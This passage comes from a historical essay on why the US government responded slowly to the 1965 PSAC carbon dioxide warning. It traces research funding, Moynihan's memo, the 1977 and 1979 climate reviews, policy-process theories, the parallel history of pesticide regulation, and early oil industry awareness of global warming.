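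This last argument was weak, because the largest swings came before civilization. In 1977 another Academy panel noted that the last ice age ended about 10,000 years ago, and that in a warm period several thousand years ago the temperature was perhaps 1.5°C higher than at present. It pointed out that farmers had bred their crops for the narrow range of climates in recorded history. Farming societies had therefore never lived through a warming of 4°C, the Conservation Foundation group's figure for doubled carbon dioxide.

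The 1966 panel wanted scientists to watch the buildup of carbon dioxide closely. It wrote that the atmosphere "is not a dump of unlimited capacity", though nobody yet knew what the capacity was. Its main conclusion was that the government should spend more on research. It said this would be hard to arrange because many agencies each supported a little of the work, but climate research had "no single natural advocate" in the government and no clear way to set its budget.

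### Money for measurements and models

Federal spending on meteorological research grew sixfold, after inflation, between 1958 and 1967. Most of that growth came before PSAC's report and had other causes, including the reaction to Sputnik. Spending then leveled off and barely kept ahead of inflation for two decades. In the mid-1960s federal agencies spent roughly $50 million a year on all kinds of meteorological research, as much as Johnson wanted for the first year of his river program. The American Institute of Physics estimates that a few percent of this went to research on climate change, which would be $1.5 million at 3 percent.

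Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide with temporary money from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program of 1957 and 1958. By 1963 his funding was in danger, and the Conservation Foundation's group pleaded for it to continue. Revelle's subpanel then asked for several more decades of precise measurements. Keeling kept going, but the government was slow to add sites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) absorbed the Weather Bureau's successor in 1970 and published a monitoring plan the next year. *Geophysical Monitoring for Climatic Change* (1971) lists Mauna Loa and the Antarctic as the only places in the world devoted to observing clean air. Only Mauna Loa had a satisfactory record of carbon dioxide, and it covered just 12 years. The yearly rise had tripled in that time, but NOAA said it needed more stations to tell whether this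 was true of the whole planet.

Climate modelers had steadier support. Congress had created the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1960, and its budget included computer modeling from the beginning. The Weather Bureau's modelers later became part of NOAA, where they built arguably the most important climate models of the period. Neither group depended on PSAC's recommendation for funding.

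The work still took much longer than the roughly two years Revelle's subpanel had hoped for. Manabe and Richard Wetherald did not publish the first results for doubled carbon dioxide from a model that combined radiation with the movement of the whole atmosphere until 1975. Modelers had also lacked good data on the atmosphere. The Nimbus-3 satellite, which NASA launched in 1969, was the first to measure temperatures at many heights over oceans, deserts and tundra, day and night. Earlier estimates of how much heat the planet absorbs and gives off turned out to be seriously wrong.

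### Moynihan's memo of 1969

The best evidence that anyone in the White House reread the 1965 report is a memo that Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of Nixon's advisers, sent to his colleague John Ehrlichman on 17 September 1969. He attached the carbon dioxide subpanel's conclusions. Moynihan (1969) wrote that it was "pretty clearly agreed" that carbon dioxide would rise 25 percent by 2000. He wrote that this could warm the air near the ground by 7°F and so raise the sea by 10 feet, which he suggested would mean the loss of New York and Washington.

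Moynihan made the warning more alarming and more certain. Seven degrees Fahrenheit is 3.9°C, almost the top of the subpanel's range, which the subpanel itself had thought probably too high. His figure of 10 feet for sea-level rise did not come from the subpanel's calculations about Antarctica, which did not tie any particular rise to the year 2000. He did acknowledge that dust in the air might cancel some of the warming.

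Moynihan listed "stop burning fossil fuels", in brackets, among the "fairly mammoth man-made efforts" that might counteract carbon dioxide, but he did not recommend it. In the 1965 report, Revelle's subpanel had suggested only reflective particles and high clouds. Moynihan asked for a worldwide monitoring system, thought the subject "a natural for NATO", and told Ehrlichman that Hubert Heffner and Robert White would know more.

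Heffner, who now held MacLeod's old post as deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology, took four months to answer. Heffner (1970) told Moynihan that the more he looked into the matter, the more he found two groups of doomsayers, one expecting dust to bring on an ice age and the other expecting people to have to "grow gills" to survive the rising sea. Because the possible consequences were so large, he wanted to find out which was right. He was asking White, who ran the agency that then included the Weather Bureau, "to devote some attention to the problem", and he planned to use the issue as an example in a speech to engineers. His office had staffed PSAC's report four years earlier, but it was now starting on the question almost from the beginning.

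White became NOAA's acting administrator, and in February 1971 he signed the foreword to its monitoring plan. NOAA wanted about six stations in very clean air around the world to measure carbon dioxide continuously, and about ten more in the United States to track dust and rain chemistry. It also proposed to measure how much carbon dioxide passes between the air and the sea. These proposals were close to what both Moynihan and Revelle's subpanel had asked for. However, NOAA credited the plan not to the 1965 report but to two newer ones, from a marine science commission in 1969 and the Council on Environmental Quality in 1970.

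In December 1971 the Office of Science and Technology proposed a larger version, with six global and ten regional stations. Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* describes a six-year program for five agencies that would have cost $23 million in its peak year, 1974. The federal government spent less than $20 million on all climate research that year, so the proposal could have more than doubled the budget. The proposal included no attempt to compare costs with benefits, which it described as "immense, but not quantifiable". The program never went ahead, and researchers at the National Security Archive could find no record of why. Nixon abolished the office in 1973.

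In 1973 NOAA opened carbon dioxide stations at Barrow in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole. With Mauna Loa, it now had four of the six stations it had planned. Only Barrow and Samoa were new locations, because Keeling's group had already measured the gas at the South Pole in the 1950s.

### Cooling, drought and the first hearings

Heffner's two groups of doomsayers were still arguing in the early 1970s. New evidence from ice sheets and the seabed suggested that the climate had sometimes changed abruptly. In 1972 several scientists wrote to Nixon to ask for more research because they thought the next ice age might begin within their lifetimes. A government panel reported in 1974 that a sudden freeze within a century was possible but not likely. Most scientists in the field probably expected warming instead.

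Politicians took more interest in climate when droughts caused famine abroad and hurt American farmers. In 1974 the president's Domestic Council proposed a national climate program, and two years later a congressional committee held the first hearings with climate change as their main subject. The members were worried about the food supply. In 1975 an Academy committee had asked for the federal climate research budget to rise from just under $20 million to nearly $80 million by 1980. Environmental groups were not pressing for this. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with smog in mind, and when the Sierra Club surveyed its local groups in 1976, they ranked climate change low or left it out.

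### *Energy and Climate*, 1977

Revelle returned to the subject as chairman of the Academy panel that wrote *Energy and Climate*. He had better evidence than in 1965. Somewhat less than half of the carbon dioxide from human activity had stayed in the air, fairly close to the subpanel's figure of one half. The panel also had Manabe and Wetherald's model, in which doubling carbon dioxide warmed the lower air at middle latitudes by 2°C to 3°C and the polar regions by three or four times as much.

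The biggest difference from 1965 was that the panel looked two centuries ahead instead of 35 years. The National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, the opening chapter, considers a world of 10 billion people that uses five times as much energy, mostly from coal. Carbon dioxide might then peak between 2150 and 2200 at four to eight times its preindustrial level. The panel took each further doubling to add another 2°C to 3°C:

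- Four times the preindustrial level is two doublings, or 4°C to 6°C.
- Eight times is three doublings, or 6°C to 9°C.

The panel summarized this as a possible warming of more than 6°C. The American Institute of Physics' history puts the 6°C warming in the middle of the twenty-first century, at least a century earlier than the panel did.

The panel argued that work should start at once, even though the decision might be 50 years away. Developing other sources of energy would take several decades, and switching to them would take decades more. Scientists might also need decades to make reliable forecasts. If governments waited until they noticed the change, it would be too late, because the effects of a century of burning fuel would take about a thousand years to fade.

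The panel also discussed harm in much more detail. Crops might have to move toward the poles, in some places onto poorer soil. The worst effects could come at the edges of the world's dry regions, where farmers already lived with drought. If the West Antarctic ice slid into the sea, sea level might rise by about 5 metres within 300 years. Revelle's earlier subpanel had worked out how long the ice would take to melt, but not what would happen if it slid into the sea.

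The reflective particles came out much worse on a second look. The panel took thin flakes of latex as an example and gave a weight and a price:

10 tons per square kilometre × $100 per ton = $1,000 per square kilometre

This is about $2,600 per square mile, compared with the subpanel's 1965 guess of $100. Covering 1 percent of the earth's surface would cost $5 billion a year. The panel added that the flakes, the main remedy in Revelle's 1965 chapter, might pile up on coasts and ruin fisheries, and that these drawbacks "may be insuperable".

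The panel asked mainly for a worldwide research program and a national Climatic Council to coordinate it. But it began its overview with the choice between fossil fuels and other energy sources, and wrote that the climate might leave "no other choice" than to replace fossil fuels. It also wanted the government to study energy-saving measures further and adopt them promptly, though it based this on the country's energy problems in general. Neither idea had been in Revelle's 1965 chapter. The New York Times covered the report on its front page on 15 July 1977, saying that scientists feared the heavy use of coal.

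This was awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who wanted the country to use more coal and less foreign oil. His science adviser, the geophysicist Frank Press, wrote to him about carbon dioxide that year, while the government was making long-term decisions about fuel, and called for a thorough analysis of the policy questions. An official at the new Department of Energy said that if carbon dioxide proved as serious as people thought, "we'll have to restructure our entire fossil fuel program". Officials there asked to increase the department's spending on carbon dioxide research from $1.5 million to as much as $30 million a year.

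Other agencies objected to the department's plan, and scientists on a new Academy board found it badly designed and too ambitious. Late in 1978, four years after the Domestic Council's proposal, Carter signed the National Climate Program Act. It created an office at NOAA that did roughly the job the Academy had imagined for its Climatic Council, but with only a few million dollars. Congress had wanted the program mainly to provide useful climate information to states and localities. The office could do little coordinating because each agency could still submit its own budget. The Department of Energy received large funding increases, although some of the money came from existing programs.

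### The two reviews of 1979

Two groups of scientists then checked how much warming to expect. The first was JASON, a group of mostly physicists who usually advised the government on military questions. They built a simple climate model and reported that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2.4°C on average, with less than 1°C at the equator and 10°C to 12°C at the poles. They admitted that the model handled clouds poorly and left out the differences between the northern and southern hemispheres.

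Their report reached the White House through the efforts of Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist at Friends of the Earth. He arranged for Gordon MacDonald, one of the report's senior scientists, to brief officials around Washington, and the two men worked their way up to Press. Press asked the Academy whether the computer models could be trusted. A panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney found the models good enough to rely on and estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, within a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

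| Estimate | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Conservation Foundation meeting, 1963 | 4°C |
| Revelle's PSAC subpanel, 1965 | Roughly 2°C to 12°C |
| *Energy and Climate*, 1977 | 2°C to 3°C at middle latitudes |
| JASON, 1979 | 2.4°C |
| Charney's panel, 1979 | 1.5°C to 4.5°C |

The main change since 1965 was that the upper estimate of warming fell. Revelle's subpanel had reckoned that a doubling of carbon dioxide would have about three times the effect of a 25 percent rise. By that rule, Charney's estimate gives 0.5°C to 1.5°C for a 25 percent rise. The subpanel's lower figure of 0.6°C falls inside this range, but its upper figure of 4°C, which Moynihan had passed on, is far outside it. The subpanel had therefore been right to suspect that its results were too high.

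Charney's panel warned that heat was already building up in the air and the sea and that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", but it did not design a policy. MacDonald went further and openly argued for taxes on carbon emissions. He and other experts also told the White House Council on Environmental Quality that warming could disrupt the world's food supply within the lifetimes of people then alive.

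Carter's officials discussed whether to tax carbon or subsidize more coal and oil, but they had reasons to put off the choice. The energy secretary, James Schlesinger, openly doubted the science, and nobody expected serious harm before the next century. One scientist remembered telling an official about a 1979 report on warming and explaining that trouble might come in fifty years. The official answered, "Get back to me in forty-nine." Revolution had also cut off Iran's oil exports, and drivers were waiting in long lines for gasoline. The administration had already committed itself to coal and to synthetic fuels, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil or gas. Officials worried that alarming statements would cause panic, so they said little in public and left the matter to further study.

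Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts attacked the government for embracing fossil fuel and ignoring the climate. Wallace Broecker, who had served on the 1965 subpanel, wrote to him in support. Broecker called carbon dioxide the world's most important environmental problem, but he asked for a better research program. Without one, he wrote, "another decade will slip by" and scientists would still have only a "rather wishy-washy image" of the planet's future. In 1980, funding for climate research stopped growing as Congress tried to balance the budget.

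## The view that the warning asked for study when no decision was pending

For fifteen years after 1965, the government responded to the carbon dioxide warning mainly by funding a small amount of research. A simple explanation is that the scientists had asked for research. Roger Revelle's subpanel gave officials no decision to make, and no pending government decision depended on carbon dioxide. The best case for this view combines the work of the political scientists Hart and Victor with Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics.

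### What the panel asked officials to do

John Tukey's panel grouped its recommendations under headings such as "Actions", "Baseline Measurement Programs" and "Research". Its advice on carbon dioxide was about measurement and research. According to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023), the panel assigned the measurements to the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), which had just absorbed the Weather Bureau. An official who accepted this advice would have needed money for instruments and scientists, but would not have had to restrict, tax or replace anything.

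The panel was bolder on other subjects, as in its proposal to tax polluters. Johnson also seems to have read the report largely as a request for more science. In his foreword, he gave "highest priority of all" to increasing the number and quality of scientists and engineers working on pollution. He singled out basic research on soil and on how air pollutants affect people, but did not mention carbon dioxide.

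The subpanel's caution, and its hope of better models within a few years, gave officials another reason to wait. Scientists also described the problem in a way that made waiting seem less risky. In the 1960s they often called the greenhouse effect "inadvertent climate modification", and some hoped at best for a small share of the government's spending on rainmaking. The American Institute of Physics argues that this name made warming sound like one more by-product of progress, which better technology could handle. The subpanel's reflective particles, at $500 million a year, fitted that impression by suggesting that the government could buy a remedy later if warming turned out to be harmful.

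Still, the 1965 report's caution probably mattered less than its lack of a request for action. Philip Meyer, in a 1965 newspaper article, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, in a 1969 White House memo, ignored that caution and wrote of disaster, but even Moynihan asked mainly for monitoring.

### Revelle and the "garbage can"

Hart and Victor's 1993 article in *Social Studies of Science* offers an account of how a warning could enter a presidential report and then lead to so little. It covers US policy on greenhouse research from 1957 to the aftermath of the 1972 United Nations environment conference. Hart and Victor use a "garbage can" model of decision-making, in which an organization is like a can that people throw problems and solutions into as they come up, and the outcome depends on what is in the can at the time.

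The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 description of the model, which lists four separate streams: problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to choose. Kingdon pointed out that people often promote a solution because it would protect their job or expand their unit, whether or not a particular problem calls for it.

Hart and Victor distinguish three streams that usually develop separately: science, policy and politics. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which someone can connect them. Senior scientists who watch for these windows act as "policy entrepreneurs". They bring a finding to officials when the officials have some reason to listen.

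In 1965 the science stream contained Revelle's work on the ocean and Charles David Keeling's measurements of rising carbon dioxide. The policy stream consisted of proposals that experts and officials were already discussing, including steadier funding for Keeling, an Academy committee on the atmosphere and a larger program of weather research.

Attention in the politics stream was on pollution that people could see and smell. Lavelle quotes Johnson telling the union leader Walter Reuther that Americans were "fussing about junkyards along the roads", and that editorial writers and garden clubs had taken up the cause. Nearly 1,000 delegates attended a White House conference on natural beauty that May. Johnson signed six environmental laws during the year, including laws on water quality, solid waste and roadside junkyards.

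Tukey's panel gave Revelle a chance to raise the issue of carbon dioxide. He was a member, and a study of pollution in general had room for an appendix on a pollutant that few voters had heard of. In a passage that Hudson quotes, Hart and Victor write that he took an "otherwise unrelated opportunity" to try to join the science and policy streams. Wallace Broecker told Lavelle that he did not remember working on the appendix, though Revelle might have asked him to review it. His recollection after fifty years is weak evidence, but it suggests that the appendix was mostly Revelle's project.

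Revelle connected science to policy, since the panel adopted his request for measurements, but he did not connect either to politics. The public wanted cleaner rivers and fewer junkyards, and Johnson could provide both without doing anything about carbon dioxide. When the panel finished, no bill, regulation or large budget request on carbon dioxide was awaiting approval. This fits Hart and Victor's finding that the report made little substantive impression on policymakers.

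Hart had drawn a more general conclusion a year earlier. Hart (1992), in *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, describes three ways in which scientists tried to win support for climate research between 1957 and 1974:

- They built institutions in which they could direct the money themselves. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, which began with 14 member universities, is probably the clearest example.
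- They took sides when agencies and factions in Congress fought over rainmaking, and supported the side that was committed to their research.
- They adopted the language of the environmental movement to interest other agencies. The 1965 subpanel's phrase "the invisible pollutant" was an early example of this kind of language.

Hart concludes that none of these was particularly successful. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the view, in which scientists asked for research and got it. The government did not open new carbon dioxide stations until 1973. Officials gave the scientists less than the little they had asked for.

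Hart and Victor were also studying support for research, not energy policy. Their model helps explain why carbon dioxide appeared in a report about pollution and then lost attention. It explains less about why nobody restricted fossil fuels, a step Revelle's subpanel had not proposed.

### A problem without a department

Johnson could deal with dirty rivers through an existing agency, but no agency was responsible for the climate. Loetscher (2022), in *A History of Unsustainability*, describes government research on the atmosphere as scattered across a dozen agencies, with little coordination and no long-term national goals. No institution had a budget line for studying how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things.

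Congress had also divided responsibility for the subject. In February 1968, Senator Henry Jackson of Washington placed an article in the Congressional Record that included carbon dioxide among several environmental threats. Oreskes and colleagues quote his comment that environmental quality was in some respects the shared responsibility of "at least four or five" standing committees of the Senate. No chairman had a strong reason to act first. The nuclear expert Alvin Weinberg similarly complained in 1974 that the global effects of energy production were "everyone's problem, and therefore no one's problem".

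The lack of a responsible department cannot explain why new measuring stations took eight years, because the panel did name an agency, ESSA, to measure carbon dioxide. ESSA was part of the Commerce Department, and Joseph Smagorinsky of the subpanel worked there. The lack of a responsible department better explains why there was no action on emissions. ESSA could measure carbon dioxide but had no authority over cars or power plants, whereas the Department of Agriculture could refuse to register a pesticide.

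A determined science adviser might have made up for this by pressing the president directly. Supporters of the institutional argument add that PSAC lost influence with Johnson during the Vietnam War. There is some evidence of growing conflict. According to Loetscher, many PSAC members opposed the war, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest scientific organization, repeatedly passed resolutions calling for a peaceful settlement between 1965 and 1972. She concludes that the war did more than anything else to turn the president against the committee.

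But her account is about Nixon, and the evidence for Johnson is much thinner. Johnson published the 1965 report and soon quoted it to Congress, so the committee evidently still had his attention when he received the carbon dioxide chapter. A later loss of influence could help explain why the White House did not return to carbon dioxide before 1969, but not why it did so little at first.

*Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, an earlier draft of the article by Oreskes and colleagues, describes another reminder to Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser. An assistant secretary of commerce sent him a 1966 report from the Interdepartmental Committee on Atmospheric Sciences. The report called carbon dioxide a form of atmospheric pollution and made its effects on the weather a research priority. Even if Hornig had taken it straight to Johnson, it would have been another request for study.

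### Who noticed the warning

Oreskes and colleagues argue that earlier histories understate how widely officials discussed carbon dioxide. They found the PSAC report in the record of a 1966 Senate hearing on air pollution. The same year, a House science subcommittee published a summary of the report that mentioned the carbon dioxide subpanel. In September 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the leading supporter of that year's Clean Air Act, told the Senate that uncontrolled air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes".

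Hart and Victor's finding therefore looks too strong if it means that hardly any policymakers knew about the warning. It looks better supported as a claim about what policymakers did in the first few years. The House subcommittee's summary included the panel's recommendations for baseline measurements and for research on how carbon dioxide enters and leaves the air. A congressman who read it would have learned that scientists wanted to study the gas, and could have supported them by voting for a research budget.

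Loetscher makes the harsher charge that the executive branch "refused to act on climate change" between 1957 and 1992. This seems unfair for 1965, because her account of the PSAC report describes no proposal to limit carbon dioxide that Johnson's officials turned down. The charge is more plausible for the years after 1977, when Revelle's Academy panel had raised the possibility of replacing fossil fuels.

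### Decisions the government was already making

The claim that no decision was pending is true only in a narrow sense. The federal government constantly made decisions about fuel. It paid for highways, promoted nuclear reactors and, through the Tennessee Valley Authority, ran some of the country's largest coal-fired power plants. Officials could have considered carbon dioxide in any of these decisions.

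A more accurate version of the view is that decisions were pending, but few people had connected them to carbon dioxide. The physicist Edward Teller, an enthusiast for nuclear power, warned a meeting of scientists in 1957 that the gas might eventually melt the polar ice caps. Two reporters wrote the same year that controlling it could require laws and international agreements that would clash with "cherished notions of free enterprise". The American Institute of Physics notes that hardly anyone else raised such questions for decades. Revelle's subpanel did not tell the officials who planned highways or power plants that its findings concerned them.

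Climate research received very little money in the mid-1960s, when no decision depended on it. The dispute over supersonic airliners shows how much difference a pending decision could make. Around 1970 the government was considering whether to subsidize a fleet of them, and critics warned that the exhaust might affect the climate. Congress paid for a Climatic Impact Assessment Program, in which more than a thousand scientists studied the threat for three years. It was one of the largest research projects up to then.

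Congress refused the subsidy in 1971, but concern about the climate did not decide the matter. The public had objected mainly to the noise and the waste of tax money. The pending decision had brought scientists money and attention, but their findings had little influence on the result.

The airliners also help with a weakness in the garbage can model. Cairney (2017) argues that Kingdon's approach is popular because its metaphor can fit most cases, but that this is also a weakness because most scholars apply it superficially. Revelle's story is easy to fit this way. Johnson did not act, so a historian can say that the streams stayed apart, but if he had acted, a historian could have said that they met. The model is more useful if it predicts that officials will pay more attention when a decision or a public demand appears, even if the science has hardly changed.

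Events in the late 1980s appear to fit that prediction. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) describes scientists and policy experts calling for action just as the United States was having extreme weather and governments had negotiated an agreement to protect the ozone layer. By 1988 many countries and organizations were debating how to respond to climate change. But scientists also had much better evidence than in 1965, so it is hard to say how much of the new interest came from good timing.

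### The pesticide report was cautious too

The 1963 pesticide report is the most obvious evidence against blaming the carbon dioxide warning's caution for the lack of action. The pesticide panel also admitted large gaps in its knowledge and asked for monitoring and research, yet Kennedy told the departments to carry out its recommendations, and Congress changed the pesticide law within a year.

Defenders of the view can reply that the pesticide panel asked for specific changes as well as research. Officials were also constantly making decisions about pesticides, whatever scientists advised, and a report could influence those decisions even if the long-term harm was uncertain.

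The outcomes of the 1963 report's requests fit this reply fairly well. Congress quickly met the precise request to end protest registration, while the vaguer goal of eliminating persistent pesticides took far longer. But companies and farmers also had far less to lose from the end of protest registration than from a ban on DDT. *Silent Spring* had also made pesticides a public issue before the panel reported, and no book had done the same for carbon dioxide. The comparison shows that caution and requests for research do not prevent action, but it cannot show that a precise request is enough to produce it.

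### Why the scientists asked for so little

Critics can also argue that the scientists may have asked for little because they expected little from the government, so the political situation would explain their modest request as well as the inaction that followed. Weather Underground quotes Weart as saying that Revelle and Keeling already understood that the buildup could have dangerous long-term effects, such as a devastating rise in sea level. According to Loetscher, the experts at the Conservation Foundation's 1963 meeting, who included Keeling, pointed out the need for alternative sources of power. Two years later, Keeling, Revelle and their colleagues left this out of their advice to the president.

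PSAC had also asked for more than research before. In 1962 its international science panel urged the government to consider a United Nations conference on "environmental contamination", but the United Nations did not hold its first global conference on the environment until 1972. Advisers who remembered that proposal had some reason to keep their next request small.

A less strategic explanation seems at least as likely. Most scientists of the period regarded warming as an interesting question that would not become a problem for many decades, if ever, and did not connect it with current policy. Even Keeling, who took the danger seriously, wrote after a 1969 symposium that most people then alive would probably never notice a problem. Someone who believed this in 1965 could sincerely think that better measurements were the right request. An early draft of the chapter with a stronger warning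 would support the critics, but nothing in the published text suggests that Revelle's group held anything back.

A larger request might have failed anyway. The panel's proposal to tax polluters was specific and made the front page, but no general federal tax on pollution followed under Johnson. Eugene Skolnikoff, the former White House science staffer who had written PSAC's 1962 paper on environmental experiments, examines a much later case in *From Science to Policy*. By the late 1990s, scientists had far stronger evidence, and the Kyoto Protocol would have committed the United States to cutting its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level, but the government was in no hurry to ask the Senate to approve it.

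Skolnikoff argues that science had put climate change on the agenda, but political and economic interests determined policy. Almost every federal agency and most committees of Congress had some claim on the subject. Politicians would also have to impose costs immediately for benefits that would arrive long after they left office. All of this was at least as true in 1965, when the evidence was weaker.

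Congress could act on an invisible future danger when the remedy was small enough. In 1977 it restricted the chemicals in spray cans that scientists thought were damaging the ozone layer, despite the industry's objections. This suggests that the subpanel had options between asking for research and asking for a national limit on fuel, though it does not show that Johnson could have limited fossil fuels, because replacing a propellant was far easier than replacing coal and oil. For example, the subpanel could have asked Johnson to issue an official report each year on what rising carbon dioxide meant for federal decisions about power plants and highways. This would have cost very little, and it would have made someone in the government answer for the problem by a fixed date.

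## The view that departments and industries with a stake resisted

Even a more specific request would have gone to officials and companies that stood to lose from it. Several historians and campaigners blame them for the slow response, arguing that they understood the warnings and then obstructed them or set them aside. Supporting this claim requires evidence that they knew about the danger and did something that held back a proposed remedy, as well as evidence of a motive. The evidence on pesticides comes fairly close to this standard. On carbon dioxide, there is strong evidence that people in government and the oil industry knew, but much weaker evidence that they blocked anything before about 1980.

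### The Department of Agriculture's two jobs

The Department of Agriculture had to help farmers produce more and also decide which farm chemicals companies could sell. Whenever it refused a pesticide, it might be denying farmers a product that its own local agents recommended. The department was also a large user of pesticides. In 1957, according to Mart, it began two large eradication campaigns, against gypsy moths in the Northeast and Midwest and against imported fire ants in the Southeast. Aircraft spread granules of dieldrin and heptachlor against the ants, and large numbers of fish, birds and other animals soon died. If the department had later ruled these chemicals unsafe, it would have condemned its own fire ant program.

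Some farmers suffered from the spraying too. Carson told the Senate Committee on Government Operations in June 1963 that federal and state spraying against gypsy moths had contaminated dairy land in New York. The milk contained illegal residues, and the state declared it unfit for sale. She added that people in Norfolk, where the department had insisted on using dieldrin, had heard that Virginia could treat their land but accepted no responsibility for injuries. Officials who did not have to pay for such damage had less reason to ask whether the spraying was worth it.

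The department's position may also have discouraged criticism from inside the government. Newsday found that many government scientists privately thought the dangers of pesticides had been studied too little, but would not criticize the department in public. By the newspaper's count, researchers had tested only 75 of 250 pesticide chemicals for long-term effects on wildlife and none for effects on people. The second figure was too low, since PSAC had described a study of volunteers who took DDT, but testing was still limited.

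The Department of Agriculture at first defended its position. The trade journal Farm Chemicals reported in July 1963 that Orville Freeman, the secretary of agriculture, had strongly defended pesticides before Senator Ribicoff's subcommittee and criticized PSAC's report. Department officials named the seven products then on sale under protest only after Ribicoff made a public threat.

Freeman changed his position in April 1964. The day after Carson died, he told the senators that the country needed a "crash program" to find alternatives to toxic pesticides, and said he was prepared to cancel registrations, depending on what the subcommittee found. New evidence had linked pesticides to the deaths of ten million fish in the Mississippi over four years. Stewart Udall, the secretary of the interior, went further that month, calling for a federal law to ban all use of DDT, endrin, dieldrin, aldrin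 and lindane. EPA canceled most uses of DDT eight years later.

### Jamie Whitten and the chemical companies

Representative Jamie Whitten chaired the House subcommittee that handled the Agriculture Department's budget, so department officials had to ask him for money every year. He came from Mississippi, a major cotton state, and cotton growers were the largest users of DDT. An official who wanted to cancel a pesticide had good reason to consider how Whitten would react.

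Whitten answered Carson with a committee report and, in 1966, a book called *That We May Live*. He argued that she had manipulated the public's fears and had not understood that people had always struggled against nature. His committee's report called pesticides "new weapons in an ancient war". He also thought the government already tested and regulated them carefully, though PSAC's panel had found that nobody knew a harmless dose for four of the chemicals used on food. The Department of Agriculture regulated pesticides, and Whitten controlled its budget as chairman. According to Mart, he relied on the department's research, and three pesticide manufacturers subsidized the printing.

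The companies had begun their own campaign in 1962. Monsanto published "The Desolate Year", a parody of *Silent Spring* in which insects, famine and disease overran a world without pesticides. A representative of Rohm and Haas, another manufacturer, argued that pests already destroyed a third of the country's potential production every year. William Darby, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University, predicted that following Carson's advice would mean "the end of all human progress". Paul Brooks, who as Carson's editor was not a neutral observer, recalled that the industry spent enormous sums ridiculing her and her book.

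The industry's best-known spokesman was Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid. In December 1962 he told reporters that misuse of pesticides had killed 89 people in 1961, while aspirin had killed 128. The comparison missed most of Carson's argument because it covered only deaths from acute poisoning, which PSAC's panel considered the easier problem, and left out wildlife and any slow effects on human health.

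The campaign did not work very well on the public. Between 10 and 15 million people watched White-Stevens and Carson on CBS in April 1963. White-Stevens warned of a return to "the Dark Ages", while Carson stayed calm. Carson's biographer Linda Lear thinks the program raised awareness dramatically and made viewers distrust the industry. The program probably helped prepare the public for PSAC's report the next month.

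The industry did better at protecting its sales. Pesticide sales grew by more than 16 percent in 1962, to $345 million, and were still growing in the spring of 1963. Farm Chemicals asked "why so much havoc when no emergency exists?" and predicted that the companies would get through the controversy.

### How much delay resistance can explain

The resistance did not affect all of the panel's recommendations equally.

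| Recommendation | Time after the May 1963 report | What resistance might explain |
|---|---|---|
| End protest registration | 1 year | Very little, because Freeman supported the change |
| Begin restricting farmers' use of DDT | 4½ years, to the first cancellations | Up to 3½ years, after the 1964 law let the Department of Agriculture make a cancellation stick |
| End nearly all use of DDT | More than 9½ years | Up to 6½ years in which the department left cotton alone, then nearly 1½ years of company appeals |
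| Protect fish and wildlife in the pesticide law | Almost 9½ years | Uncertain, though the department kept the final say on registrations until 1970 |
| Recheck the data behind old tolerances | More than 25 years | Uncertain, because EPA was responsible for most of this time |

The strongest case is cotton, which the department left alone for all of the 6½ years when it could have acted. This fits the idea that the department was protecting farmers and manufacturers but does not prove it. A letter in which Whitten told officials to leave cotton alone, for example, would be better proof, but Mart quotes none. The department also had to be ready to defend any cancellation at a hearing, and the case against DDT was weaker in 1964 than in 1972. The entries in the table are therefore upper limits on the delay that resistance caused.

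Mart attributes the continued use of pesticides less to this resistance than to the moderation of Carson and her supporters, who kept reassuring people that they did not want to ban all pesticides. This made reform easier to accept, but it also let farmers, companies and officials agree to end the worst abuses without changing much else. Mart also cites the political scientist Christopher Bosso, who blames farm policy. The government limited how much land farmers could plant and paid them subsidies, which led to overproduction and falling prices. Farmers looked for cheaper ways to grow more on each acre, and chemicals were one of the easiest. They would have had this incentive even if Whitten and the manufacturers had stayed silent.

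The historian Thomas Dunlap goes further, writing that neither *Silent Spring* nor the controversy changed pesticide use or regulation "in any significant way". His claim is too strong about regulation, because Congress closed the protest loophole in 1964. It is more convincing about farming, where other chemicals, some of them more toxic, replaced DDT.

### Frank Ikard's speech to the oil industry

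The oil industry learned of the carbon dioxide warning almost at once. Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), spoke at its annual meeting days after Johnson released PSAC's 1965 report. *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (Franta, 2018) brought the speech to light more than half a century later.

Ikard summarized the warning accurately. In the passage that DeSmog reprints, he called it one of the report's most important predictions. He told his members that by 2000, carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might so change the earth's heat balance "as possibly to cause marked changes in climate". PSAC's panel had been similarly cautious.

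He also predicted that the report would "fan emotions, raise fears, and bring demands for action", according to Climate Files' *1965 API President "Meeting the Challenges of 1966"*. He asked oil companies to explain their point of view better and said the industry was most effective when it could "strike a single note". He had already warned Johnson about wasting money and time on false starts.

The speech shows that the industry's main lobbyist understood the warning and wanted his members to work together in Washington, but not that he planned to fight limits on carbon dioxide. Congress was strengthening the laws on water pollution and car exhaust, and PSAC's panel had suggested taxing pollution and replacing the ordinary car engine. Oil companies had much more to fear from these laws and proposals than from a request to measure carbon dioxide, so these may have been the "demands for action"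 he had in mind.

### What the industry knew before it argued in public

Franta also describes an earlier warning in The Conversation's *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words*. In a Delaware archive, he found the transcript of a 1959 petroleum conference where Edward Teller told oil executives and others about global warming. Teller warned that the warming could be "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York". Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's climate messages, quoted the speech to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024.

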